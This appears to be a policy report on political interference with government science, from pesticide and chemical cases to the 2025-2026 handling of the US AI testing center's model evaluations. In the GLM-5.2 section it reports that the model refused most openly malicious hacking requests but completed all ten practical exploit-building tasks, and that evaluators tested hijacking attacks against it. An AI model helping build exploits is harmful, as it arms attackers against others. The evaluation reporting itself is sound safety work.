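Dicamba is a weedkiller that can drift and damage nearby crops. In October 2018, the EPA extended its approval of three dicamba products for use on crops bred to tolerate it. The agency's Inspector General reported in May 2021 that the EPA had not followed its normal procedure in making this decision. Senior officials in the chemical safety office had been unusually involved, and as a result, some of the staff's conclusions had been changed or omitted in scientific documents. The office had also skipped required internal peer reviews.

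A federal appeals court had already thrown out the approvals, in June 2020. The judges compared the decision with the evidence in the EPA's own files and held that the agency had understated some risks and ignored others, so they didn't need to decide whether anyone had interfered. For instance, the EPA had claimed not to know whether farmers' complaints overstated or understated the damage, although the record showed that a great deal of damage went unreported.

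An official could likewise call the evidence from an AI test too uncertain to support either conclusion when it clearly supports one. In the dicamba case, judges could check the claim because a pesticide approval has legal force, which an AI evaluation normally lacks, and because the agency had to supply its record.

The remedy took 19 months even with a court involved. Farmers had sprayed through the 2019 season, and the EPA let them use existing supplies through July 2020.

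The Inspector General recommended that senior managers document any changes they make to scientific analyses and conclusions, along with their reasons. Such documentation would be one of the easiest ways to protect an AI assessment. An appointee could still question the staff's work, but anyone investigating later would know who had made each change.

### Formaldehyde after the 2025 order

A more recent dispute at the EPA concerns formaldehyde, a carcinogen commonly used in wood products and glues. The agency finished evaluating its risks in January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office. In December 2025, under new leaders, the agency publicly proposed revised values that would nearly double the concentration it considered safe to inhale.

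The scientific question was how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. The January evaluation had assumed that cancer risk falls with exposure but never reaches zero. The revision instead assumed a threshold below which exposure does not cause cancer. On this view, irritation of the eyes and airways appears at lower concentrations than cancer does, so a limit that prevents irritation will also prevent cancer.

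The World Health Organization reasoned similarly when it set its 2010 guideline for formaldehyde in indoor air. The EPA also defended the revision as a response to outside scientists who had reviewed its earlier work, and it still found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk.

Critics could cite equally respectable support for the stricter approach. The National Academies had reviewed a draft of the EPA's underlying health assessment in 2023 and found that the evidence supported its conclusions about the hazard and the size of the risk. That assessment linked formaldehyde to leukemia as well as to cancers of the nose and throat, and it isn't obvious that preventing irritation in the nose would prevent a cancer that starts in the bone marrow. Critics also objected that two senior officials in the chemical safety office had worked for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade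 group, which had long argued for a threshold.

The officials' past employment justifies examining their reasoning closely, but it doesn't make that reasoning wrong. An integrity complaint would be hard to sustain in this case because both methods have serious scientific defenders. Even NIST's 2024 order, which was stricter than the current rules, didn't cover a politically convenient choice between defensible assumptions.

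Unlike with PFBS, the EPA published the new values as a proposal, with its reasoning, and invited comments before making them final. Toxicologists who disagreed could see which assumption had changed. In the hacking example, new leaders might decide that only a tenth of a model's skill at puzzles carries over to real networks, which would cut the estimated chance of a major attack from 3% to 0.3%. Outsiders could at least argue about the new assumption if the leaders announced it and applied it to every company's models, but they might never notice it if the leaders wrote it into one report during final clearance.

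### How the cases came to light

The table covers the three cases in which investigators reported findings.

| Case | What officials changed | Who judged it | Time until a finding | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane Dorian | Public criticism of a forecast office's message | Outside panel, then a NOAA official | Nine months | Ten recommendations, no sanctions |
| PFBS | One safe dose became a range | The EPA's new leaders, then its Inspector General | Three weeks, then more than two years | Withdrawal and reissue |
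| Dicamba | Staff conclusions changed or left out | A court (on the approval), then the Inspector General | 19 months, then 31 months | The court overturned the approvals |

Staff knew about the changes well before any investigator did. The Birmingham forecasters could read the Dorian statement about them as soon as it came out, and the scientists who wrote the PFBS assessment saw the new values 13 days before publication. The Washington Times (2019) reported that within days of the Dorian statement, NOAA's research chief, Craig McLean, publicly praised the forecasters and announced an investigation. People inside the agencies could therefore detect the edits fairly easily, but it was much harder to get someone with enough authority to act before publication.

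The scientists who wrote the PFBS assessment refused to sign it, so the January version named nobody. EPA health assessments had traditionally named their authors and reviewers, and a reader who knew this might have wondered why this one did not. If the AI testing center always listed its evaluators, they could also protest by withholding their names, without leaking anything or filing a complaint.

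These cases provide little evidence that integrity policies deter senior officials. Volz found that people at NOAA and the Commerce Department were, at best, inconsistently aware of how the policy applied to the Dorian statement, and a rule can't deter people who don't know it covers them. At the EPA, some of those involved clearly knew the policy, but the appointees had only weeks left in office and so had little to fear from a slow investigation.

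Three known failures are too few to estimate how often the policies fail, and investigators chose these cases because something had visibly gone wrong. The policies may have prevented other alterations without leaving a record. If an official wants a finding softened but drops the idea after a lawyer says the policy forbids it, an inspector general has nothing to investigate. This may have happened often or almost never. Investigation files also omit edits that nobody reported, including those that scientists made themselves because they expected trouble.

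### Settled methods and new ones

Altered weather and chemical findings are easier to spot than altered AI evaluations would be, because the methods are older. Scientists in three EPA offices told investigators that they had never seen anyone use two database factors to create a range. AI testers have few such conventions. The center's DeepSeek evaluation used nine benchmarks, while its joint estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability relied on one. A new threshold or an unusual way of combining scores might therefore look like ordinary progress.

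The hurricane forecast was also tested within days, when Dorian missed Alabama. A warning about an AI model may never be tested this way. If no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have led hospitals and power companies to improve their defenses. An official who had weakened the warning could cite the lack of attacks as proof that the change was right.

In AI evaluations, unlike in much of toxicology, investigators can establish the raw result from computer logs, provided that someone outside the official's control has kept them. The PFBS assessment had outside reviewers who had seen the earlier draft. For Kimi K3, the British institute that shared the work could play a similar role, because it would know if the American center published something different from what the two had found. When the center runs a test alone, no outside partner is in a position to notice such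 a change.

Delays also matter more for AI. When an agency corrects a safe dose three weeks late, the contaminated soil is still there, and the cleanup can use the right number. A warning about a downloadable model would be of little use after nine months, the time NOAA took to decide the Dorian complaints.

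## Audits and staff surveys of integrity policies

The Dorian, PFBS and dicamba investigators each examined one case. Auditors and survey researchers have asked broader questions, such as how well agencies carry out their integrity policies and how often scientists notice interference. They have good evidence that many employees didn't know the rules or didn't report what they saw, but much less evidence on whether the rules prevented any interference.

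### Nine agencies and their complaint counts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed nine agencies for *Scientific Integrity Policies* (2019). It compared each agency's policy with White House guidance and checked what the agency had done to carry out the policy. It didn't try to establish how often officials interfered with science. GAO chose the nine from the agencies that spend the most on research in their own facilities, so the results don't necessarily apply to the rest of the government.

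All nine policies were generally consistent with the guidance. Eight agencies had an official to oversee the policy, and seven had written procedures for complaints. But only four had evaluated, or planned to evaluate, how their policies were working. The EPA, for instance, had surveyed all its employees in 2016. NIST and NOAA were among the five that had not evaluated theirs.

NIST hadn't trained its staff in the policy either. Its officials told GAO that integrity was "the heart" of the agency's culture, that they relied on word of mouth, and that NIST doesn't directly use its research to make policy or regulations. That last point was a reasonable description of a measurement laboratory, but it is less reassuring now that NIST tests AI models for dangers that other agencies may have to act on.

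OSTP's general counsel thought GAO should have tied its recommendations to evidence of actual integrity problems. This was a fair criticism, since the audit mostly checked paperwork, but an agency that has never evaluated its policy is unlikely to have such evidence.

GAO also collected complaint counts. NOAA's figure includes allegations of research misconduct, which the agency didn't count separately.

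| Agency | Period | Allegations | Violations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPA | Fiscal 2012–2017 | 70 | 18 |
| US Geological Survey | Fiscal 2010–2017 | 12 | 2 |
| NOAA | Fiscal 2012–2017 | 11 | 0 |
| Agricultural Research Service | May 2014–2017 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST | From December 2011 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | From April 2012 | 0 | 0 |
| Office of Fossil Energy | From March 2012 | 0 | 0 |

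The Transportation Department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, cited its lack of formal complaints as evidence that its policy was effective. GAO told the department that a lack of allegations is not a reliable measure of a policy's effectiveness. The whistleblower group PEER, by contrast, thought low numbers of complaints meant that the policies had failed. According to SEJ's *Scientific Integrity Policies Now Dead Letters* (2019), PEER pointed out that few people had complained at the Interior Department, which had upheld none of their complaints since 2015.

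The number of complaints is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose officials at an agency improperly alter 40 findings a year and staff report 10% of them, which makes four complaints. If a new policy cuts the alterations to 20 and better training raises the reporting rate to 40%, the agency receives eight complaints, even though interference has fallen by half. Complaints could also fall to zero because the agency has intimidated staff out of reporting.

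EPA officials gave a similar explanation for the 70 allegations at their agency, saying it had encouraged staff to come forward. The share of complaints an agency upholds is not much more informative. The EPA found violations in about a quarter of its cases and NOAA found none, but NOAA may have had weaker complaints, stricter standards of proof, or investigators reluctant to blame anyone.

### Unreported interference at the health agencies

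In *Scientific Integrity* (2022), GAO audited four health agencies central to the pandemic response: the federal office for health emergencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the CDC. None had a procedure that defined political interference or explained how to report it, and none could identify a formal internal complaint about it from 2010 through 2021.

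GAO interviewed 16 employees of the CDC, FDA and NIH and opened a confidential hotline for two months. Employees from all three agencies described incidents that they considered political interference but had not reported. Some feared retaliation, some did not know how to report, and others assumed their leaders already knew. A few at the CDC and FDA believed the interference had led to altered or suppressed findings. NIH officials had told GAO that they had no procedure because NIH had not experienced political interference, but one NIH employee described an apparent instance.

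The audit can't show how common interference was. GAO spoke to few people, chose some offices because of earlier allegations there, and didn't verify the accounts. It may also have missed some incidents. At the health department's request, an agency liaison sat in on each interview unless the employee objected, and nobody GAO contacted at the FDA center that regulates vaccines agreed to talk. Still, if even one account is accurate, interference occurred during the twelve years in which nobody filed a formal complaint.

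The agencies then did much of what GAO had recommended. By October 2024, the health department, CDC, FDA and NIH had all adopted policies that defined political interference, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. The department launched an optional training course in January 2025. By March, 131 people at the CDC, 120 at the FDA and 175 at NIH had taken it, a small fraction of the thousands each agency employs. Two months later, the order on Gold Standard Science required agencies to return to their policies of January 2021, which for these agencies were the ones GAO had found inadequate.

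### Surveys of federal scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists runs the largest surveys, usually with a university. Its response rates have fallen steeply, judging by the figures in its *Surveys of Scientists at Federal Agencies* and later reports.

| Year | Surveyed | Sent to | Replies | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | Fish and Wildlife Service | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | Nearly 30% |
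| 2007 | EPA | Nearly 5,500 | Almost 1,600 | About 29% |
| 2010 | Food safety staff at two agencies | Nearly 8,000 | Over 1,700 | About 22% |
| 2018 | 16 agencies | Over 63,000 | Over 4,200 | About 7% |
| 2022 | Six agencies | Over 46,000 | About 1,700 | Under 4% |

SEJ's *Federal Agencies* reports that in 2018 an average of 50% of respondents across the 16 agencies agreed that political interests hindered science-based decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) reports 35% for 2022, but that figure came from six agencies, so the two aren't directly comparable.

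In the 2022 survey, 26% of respondents (456 people) said someone had asked or told them to omit politically contentious words from their scientific work. Sixteen percent said they had received a request or order to avoid certain topics, and 23% said they had censored themselves.

The 26% may not represent all the scientists surveyed, because more than 96% of them didn't answer and nobody knows how their experiences differed. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. If no one else had received such a request, the true share would be 1%, since 456 is 1% of 46,000. The true share could be lower than 26% if scientists with grievances were more likely to respond, or higher if frightened ones were less likely to. The survey is therefore better evidence that such requests occurred than of how often they did, and some of the requests may have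 been ordinary editing.

Trends can be more informative, provided that similar people respond each time. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) compared the 2018 answers with earlier surveys and found more reports of political interference at the EPA and the Fish and Wildlife Service, but not at the CDC or FDA. All four agencies worked under the same president and had integrity policies that followed the same 2010 guidance. Goldman and colleagues concluded that leadership and the working environment matter as well as clear policies.

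The Union of Concerned Scientists credited stronger integrity policies for much of the improvement it found in its 2022 survey. Morale was up, and 79% of respondents said their agency had followed its policy. But the survey ran in September and October 2022, before OSTP issued its framework in January 2023 and before most agencies rewrote their policies. Respondents were therefore mostly describing work under a new president and new leaders, with the old rules still in place. Of those who knew of the White House's efforts, 63% expected them to protect scientists better.

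Requests to omit contentious words had not clearly become less common either. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of respondents reporting them fell at the EPA (from 37% to 31%), the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Department of Agriculture, but rose at the CDC (from 30% to 36%), the FDA and NOAA.

The group lists no survey of federal scientists since 2022. Other researchers ran surveys after January 2025, but those focused more on the disruption of research than on integrity policies. Firsthand Accounts (2025) gathered answers from almost 1,400 members of scientific societies, including some federal employees. The Wildlife Society, which helped create that survey, said the societies had sent it to tens of thousands of scientists in ecology, evolution and marine science. A SciOPS survey of academic scientists found that 55% had edited keywords, possibly to avoid political trouble. That might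 be a form of self-censorship, but federal integrity policies mainly cover people who work for the government.

### What NIST staff knew

NIST surveyed its staff for three weeks in May 2023, before the government had an AI testing center. It invited all 3,416 federal employees and 4,646 associates, such as guest researchers. Andrews and Zwolak report that 373 employees (10.9%) and 33 associates (0.7%) responded. The survey is therefore very weak evidence about the associates, who made up more than half of the people invited.

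Half of the respondents didn't know NIST had an integrity policy until they saw the survey, and only a quarter had read the policy. About 73% didn't know how to report a concern. Awareness among all staff may have been lower, since people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to respond.

In 2020, GAO closed its recommendation on training at NIST after NIST gave employees access to a NOAA training module, according to GAO's online update. Three years later, only 16% of the respondents who knew about NIST's policy had learned of it from online training, so most of NIST's staff evidently hadn't absorbed the training.

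The respondents were much more positive about NIST itself. More than 85% agreed that scientists there could work without fear of coercion to alter data or findings. But only 46% agreed that their managers consistently supported staff who took scientifically defensible but controversial positions. Most of the others were neutral or felt unable to judge. NIST scientists seldom needed this support, but an evaluator who reports that a popular AI model is dangerous might need it.

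More than 90% of respondents said they would be comfortable reporting a concern. About 70% would go to their supervisor, and only about 16% would go to the Scientific Integrity Officer. The officer might never hear of a problem that a supervisor settled or ignored, so the officer's complaint count could miss most concerns even at an agency where people were willing to speak up.

That count has risen but is still very small. NIST reported no allegations from December 2011 until the 2019 audit. The officer received one allegation between June 2022 and September 2023 and dismissed it as a difference of scientific opinion. In fiscal 2024, staff brought five concerns, including the two about delayed approvals in which NIST found no undue influence. Andrews and Zwolak classified two of the others as authorship questions and the third as possible plagiarism, which turned out to be an honest mistake.

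NIST began training staff in the policy that year, so greater awareness could explain the increase, but the numbers are so small that it could also be chance.

During fiscal 2024, NIST moved its publication clearance program into the Research Protections Office, whose director, Anne Andrews, was also the integrity officer. Employees who complained about slow clearance could therefore be complaining to the head of the office responsible for it. The two complaints that year may have involved other approvals or come before the move. The arrangement also lets the officer fix bottlenecks, and the office did revise the clearance process. In 2023, only about a quarter of respondents said they could predict how long it would take to clear a paper. When staff don't know how long clearance normally takes, they can't easily recognize a politically motivated delay.

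NIST (2025) designed a new survey after the Gold Standard Science order, repeating many of the earlier questions and adding ten that tested whether staff could define terms such as "replicability" and "falsifiability". None of the questions covered whether anyone had pressed staff to change or withhold a finding, and NIST told staff not to include allegations in the comment section. NIST promised to post summary results, but it is unclear whether it has. The results could show whether awareness has improved, but not how often officials interfere.

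### Counting attacks on science

The Union of Concerned Scientists also counts what it calls attacks on science, which Barbati-Dajches defines as "instances of political interference with scientific work". Barbati-Dajches reports that the group had recorded 574 under the second Trump administration by April 30, 2026. Its earlier totals were 98 for George W. Bush's eight years in office, 19 for Obama's eight, and 206 for Trump's first four.

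The definition is broad. The main tactics listed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2023 report include editing or suppressing studies, reducing access to data, politicizing grants, sidelining advisory committees, keeping scientists from conferences, and issuing rules without considering science when the process would normally require it. Some of these are policy decisions that an integrity rule might not forbid. The definition also leaves unclear whether an order that cancels grants at ten agencies counts as one attack or ten.

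The total is therefore not a count of altered findings, and the group that compiles it campaigns for stronger integrity rules. The group recorded about 37 attacks a month in the second Trump administration, compared with about four a month in the first. An increase this large is good reason to think that political intervention in science became more common, though some of it may be due to the group searching harder or classifying events differently.

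Such a tally is a poor way to judge a single policy. The group had recorded 327 attacks when Trump signed the Gold Standard Science order in May 2025, or about 80 a month. Over the next eleven months, it recorded another 247, or about 22 a month. The monthly number would probably have fallen even without the order, because a new administration makes many of its biggest changes in its first months.

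Critics of integrity policies can make a similar mistake if they treat incident counts as evidence that the policies fail. An earlier tracker listed the most incidents at the EPA, the Interior Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, all of which had integrity policies. But these agencies regulate chemicals and drugs, manage public land, and issue health advice, so companies and politicians have strong reasons to press them to change their conclusions. Their staff may also be more willing to report interference, and more journalists and advocacy groups watch them. Few major science agencies lacked a policy, so there were few to compare these three with.

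### A fairer comparison

To measure a policy's effect, researchers would need to know how often officials improperly changed findings with and without the policy, under similar political pressure. They could compare the drafts scientists submitted with the published versions, and have outside experts judge whether each important change had a scientific justification. The experts shouldn't know which policy was in force at the time. This method would detect rewritten summaries, and the dates on the drafts would show long delays, but it would miss tests that officials never allowed to start.

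Agencies adopted their stricter policies at different times, which offers a chance for such a comparison. The FDA issued its policy in December 2023 and the CDC in October 2024, both under President Biden. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the share of improperly changed reports fell from 10% to 6% at the FDA between 2023 and mid-2024, and from 12% to 11% at the CDC, which still had its old policy. The estimated effect would be

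(6 − 10) − (11 − 12) = −3 percentage points

Subtracting the CDC's change removes influences that affected both agencies equally, such as a general shift in White House pressure, but not those that affected only the FDA, such as a dispute over one drug. The return to older policies in 2025 would be harder to study this way, because many agencies got new leaders and lost staff at about the same time.

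An AI testing center produces too few reports for auditors to estimate precisely, from a random sample, how often reports are improperly changed. If auditors examined 20 randomly chosen reports and found no improper changes, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. But with so few reports, an inspector could check every one against its original draft and computer logs.

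## What happened to the government's AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026

No inspector has publicly reported checking the AI testing center's evaluations against their drafts and logs. The public record consists of official texts, the evaluations themselves, and news reports that mostly rely on unnamed sources. It shows officials controlling what the center publishes and, according to the news reports, whom its staff answer to, but it doesn't show anyone changing a score.

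### The report NIST never published

In a red-teaming exercise for NIST in the fall of 2024, outside researchers attacked AI systems to find weaknesses. They wrote a report on the vulnerabilities they found and the attacks they used, but it never came out. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, noting that it was January 2025 at the time and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions".

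The evidence about the motive is weaker. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the aim was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

If those people were right, someone at NIST or in the outgoing administration could have shelved the report just because they expected trouble, without any request from the new administration. A former NIST staffer also said it had already been "very difficult" to release such studies under President Biden.

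The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 then called for the same kind of red-teaming, so it is less clear that the new officials would have objected to the report. But the plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. This was an open policy decision that altered no finding, but testers who follow the revised framework may never look for problems in those areas.

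NIST still published some work on AI risks. In November 2025, it issued a report on a related pilot from its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program.

### Two new names and a narrower set of reports

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes his complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". A year later, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing, citing national security.

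The center was renamed CAISSI between September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the order on "super intelligence", and October 12, when Reuters used the new name. Neither renaming changed a finding. According to NIST, the center's duties still include evaluating both American and foreign systems.

The center's published work is narrower than that. NIST's list of the center's news up to early June 2026 includes two pre-release model tests, which the old institute ran with its British counterpart. After the first renaming, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the only developer named in the list as having had its models evaluated. Even if each of those evaluations is accurate, the public would still get a lopsided picture, because it would hear about the weaknesses of Chinese models and little about those of American ones.

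The announcements also differed in tone. In September 2025, NIST's headline was that its first DeepSeek evaluation "finds shortcomings and risks". The May 2026 headline was neutral and gave only the model's name, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI summarized the technical results fairly, giving margins of error for its finding that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier and reporting that the gap was much smaller on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen.

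Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote in a letter that the center's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). His wording was too broad, because flaws in some of one company's models don't show that Chinese models in general are unsafe. But Budd was speaking for himself in support of the center's work, and he did not alter its reports.

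Rumman Chowdhury, who specializes in auditing AI systems, criticized the evaluations more broadly in May. She told Fortune (2026) that evaluations "are a policy tool, they are not actually data-driven", and that she feared the administration wanted to own and wield them. The DeepSeek evaluations did rest on data, so her criticism applies better to the choice of which models to test and which results to publish.

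### The spring of 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, lost his job as the center's director after four days. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened to remove him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It is less clear whether he left the center altogether, since a note on Mitchell's article states that an earlier version had said he would.

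Also in April, according to a senior Commerce official, Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the center: Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters relayed this claim from The Information, a technology news site.

Testing continued to expand. On May 5, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements and gave no explanation.

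### The order of June 2

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a new system for testing advanced models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

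Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer jointly choose which partners get early access, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defenses. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

The order gives NIST a minor part. The three agencies had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, but the final determination belongs to the NSA's director. The order is slightly unclear about what he determines, because it refers only to "such a determination" after a passage on both setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers and researchers. Most readers would take that to mean the threshold, or whether a given model meets it. In the letter, Budd interprets it as the power to decide when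 to share the assessments.

On either reading, the most important federal threshold for AI risk is now outside the Commerce Department and out of public view. The order doesn't require the agencies to publish the threshold, explain it, or record changes to it. The order covers only hacking, so it gives no threshold for AI help with biological or chemical weapons, which the center also tests for.

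Security agencies are a reasonable choice for this work. The NSA knows far more than NIST about how real attackers operate, which is the hardest part of turning a test score into an estimate of harm. CISA is in a weaker position. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, who are the people most likely to notice and object to an unusual change to a threshold.

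### The reported instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's unnamed sources identified Cairncross as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

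The instruction reportedly came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the President's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

The executive order requires a classified process for testing hacking ability, but it doesn't mention the center or direct NIST to stop publishing unclassified work. Someone must have decided separately to hold the center's reports, and the administration has not published that decision or a date for reviewing it.

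Security may not have been the only motive. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that the center was already doing. On June 18, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were at odds over who should lead the government's response to AI, though the White House insisted they were working closely together. A rivalry between two offices could lead officials to silence a third for reasons unrelated to its reports' contents. There is no public evidence that anyone ordered the pause to bury a particular result.

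Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He supported the administration's efforts to protect critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise, but he asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help the companies and researchers who build and test models. His office released the letter four days later under a blunter headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

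The center's findings also seem to have had little influence inside the government, which would give officials less reason to alter them. The center had apparently tested the technology days before the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the technology's abilities. Transformer nonetheless concluded that the outcome depended on a struggle among senior advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders.

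### What the center published in July

On July 17, more than five weeks after the reported pause, the center released a 21-page evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model of its kind when it came out on June 16. Its overall ability was similar to that of an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of an Anthropic model released about four months earlier.

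The evaluation also gave scores for American models. The table shows some of them, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building software exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
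| High school competition math | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The summary fits these numbers. GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics but was far behind in hacking and in rewriting programs. The gap on the hacking puzzles is the least certain. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points, and the standard errors of the two scores are 2.9 and 3.0. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

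√(2.9² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.2 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 1 point to 17. On building exploits, the gap is 16.7 points with a standard error of only 1.4, which leaves no real doubt about which model is better.

The center reported results that favored the Chinese model as well as those that didn't. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and disclosed that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack meant to hijack it while it worked with email and documents. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten practical exploit-building tasks the staff gave it. The summary described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed", which seems right.

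The evaluation marks DeepSeek V4's 32% on the hacking puzzles as an estimate because the staff ran only some of the puzzles and used item response theory to estimate the results for the rest. The method is legitimate, but the score depends on modeling choices as well as the number of puzzles solved. Without the note, readers would probably have assumed that the model had attempted every puzzle.

According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center finished the work on July 8, the date on the cover, and released it on July 17. The text gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so somebody edited the document after the center had supposedly completed it. Updating a market value is harmless, and nothing suggests that anyone changed the scores. But readers can detect this edit only because the editor included a date, and they couldn't tell from the published file whether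 someone had also softened the wording.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed on July 23.

### A framework that stays private

The White House announced on August 3 that agencies had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. An official confirmed that the agencies had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, the White House met with AI companies to go over the text. Three sources said there was no plan to release it publicly (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

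Other people who had attended briefings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and excludes open models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." They said various officials will take part in each review, and no single office will be in charge.

The June order required secrecy for the hacking benchmarks and called for confidentiality when companies share their models, but it didn't tell agencies to hide the framework itself. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know the thresholds, which models are covered, or which partners get early access.

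### Staff who answer to the White House

In October, an unnamed White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. The White House and the department did not immediately comment to Reuters.

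On November 8, the Associated Press published a similar account, which ABC News carried. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

These accounts support each other but differ in detail. Reuters described a plan to move three people under two named superiors, while the AP described an informal arrangement with an office it did not name. Neither account is based on a published order. An informal arrangement makes responsibility harder to trace, because no document specifies whose approval a report needs or whether the testers may refuse a request.

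Kratsios's role creates a conflict with the integrity rules. His office writes the guidance on Gold Standard Science, and the Commerce Department's integrity officer must keep the department's rules consistent with it. If the reports are right, Kratsios would also supervise some of the people whose findings those rules are supposed to protect.

The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It replied that President Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. The reply doesn't contradict the AP's account or explain why the center stopped publishing.

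The AP quoted critics who worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. It did not report that anyone had done so.

### What stopped and what continued

The AP's statement that the center had stopped publishing is hard to reconcile with the two assessments released in July. Most likely, the June pause allowed exceptions or ended for a few weeks, and publication then stopped again. The AP reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In late November, the center's page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

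Officials may instead have meant to stop only reports on closed American models. Both July assessments covered Chinese models that anyone could download or would soon be able to, and the August framework reportedly exempts open models. But the center was already publishing little about American models, so an instruction limited to them would have stopped few reports, unless some were awaiting release. Officials may also have approved the July reports one at a time. The administration has not released the text of the instruction, which would settle the question.

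Testing continued after June, according to two sources who spoke to Transformer, but the public stopped getting the center's assessments of particular models. NIST kept publishing guidance on how to test, including a planning manual for AI evaluations on September 18, though the manual's listed authors work on a separate NIST program.

Some results can still reach the public through OpenAI and Anthropic, which describe outside testing in the documents they publish with new models. Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American center. The center may have found some that the companies left out, or it may have had too few staff to find any.

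### Which rules applied

The table matches each event with the closest of the seven changes from the hypothetical hacking test. The order on Gold Standard Science was also in force from May 2025, but it exempts national security work by default.

| Event | Basis for the account | Closest change | Integrity rule in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming report unpublished, around January 2025 | A participant; unnamed sources for the motive | Withhold the report | NIST 2024; also Commerce's first order from January 15 |
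| Renamings, June 2025 and fall 2026 | Official statements | None | NIST 2019; Commerce 2026 for the second |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, May 2026 | Published evaluation | None | NIST 2019 |
| Director removed, April 2026 | News reports | None | NIST 2019 |
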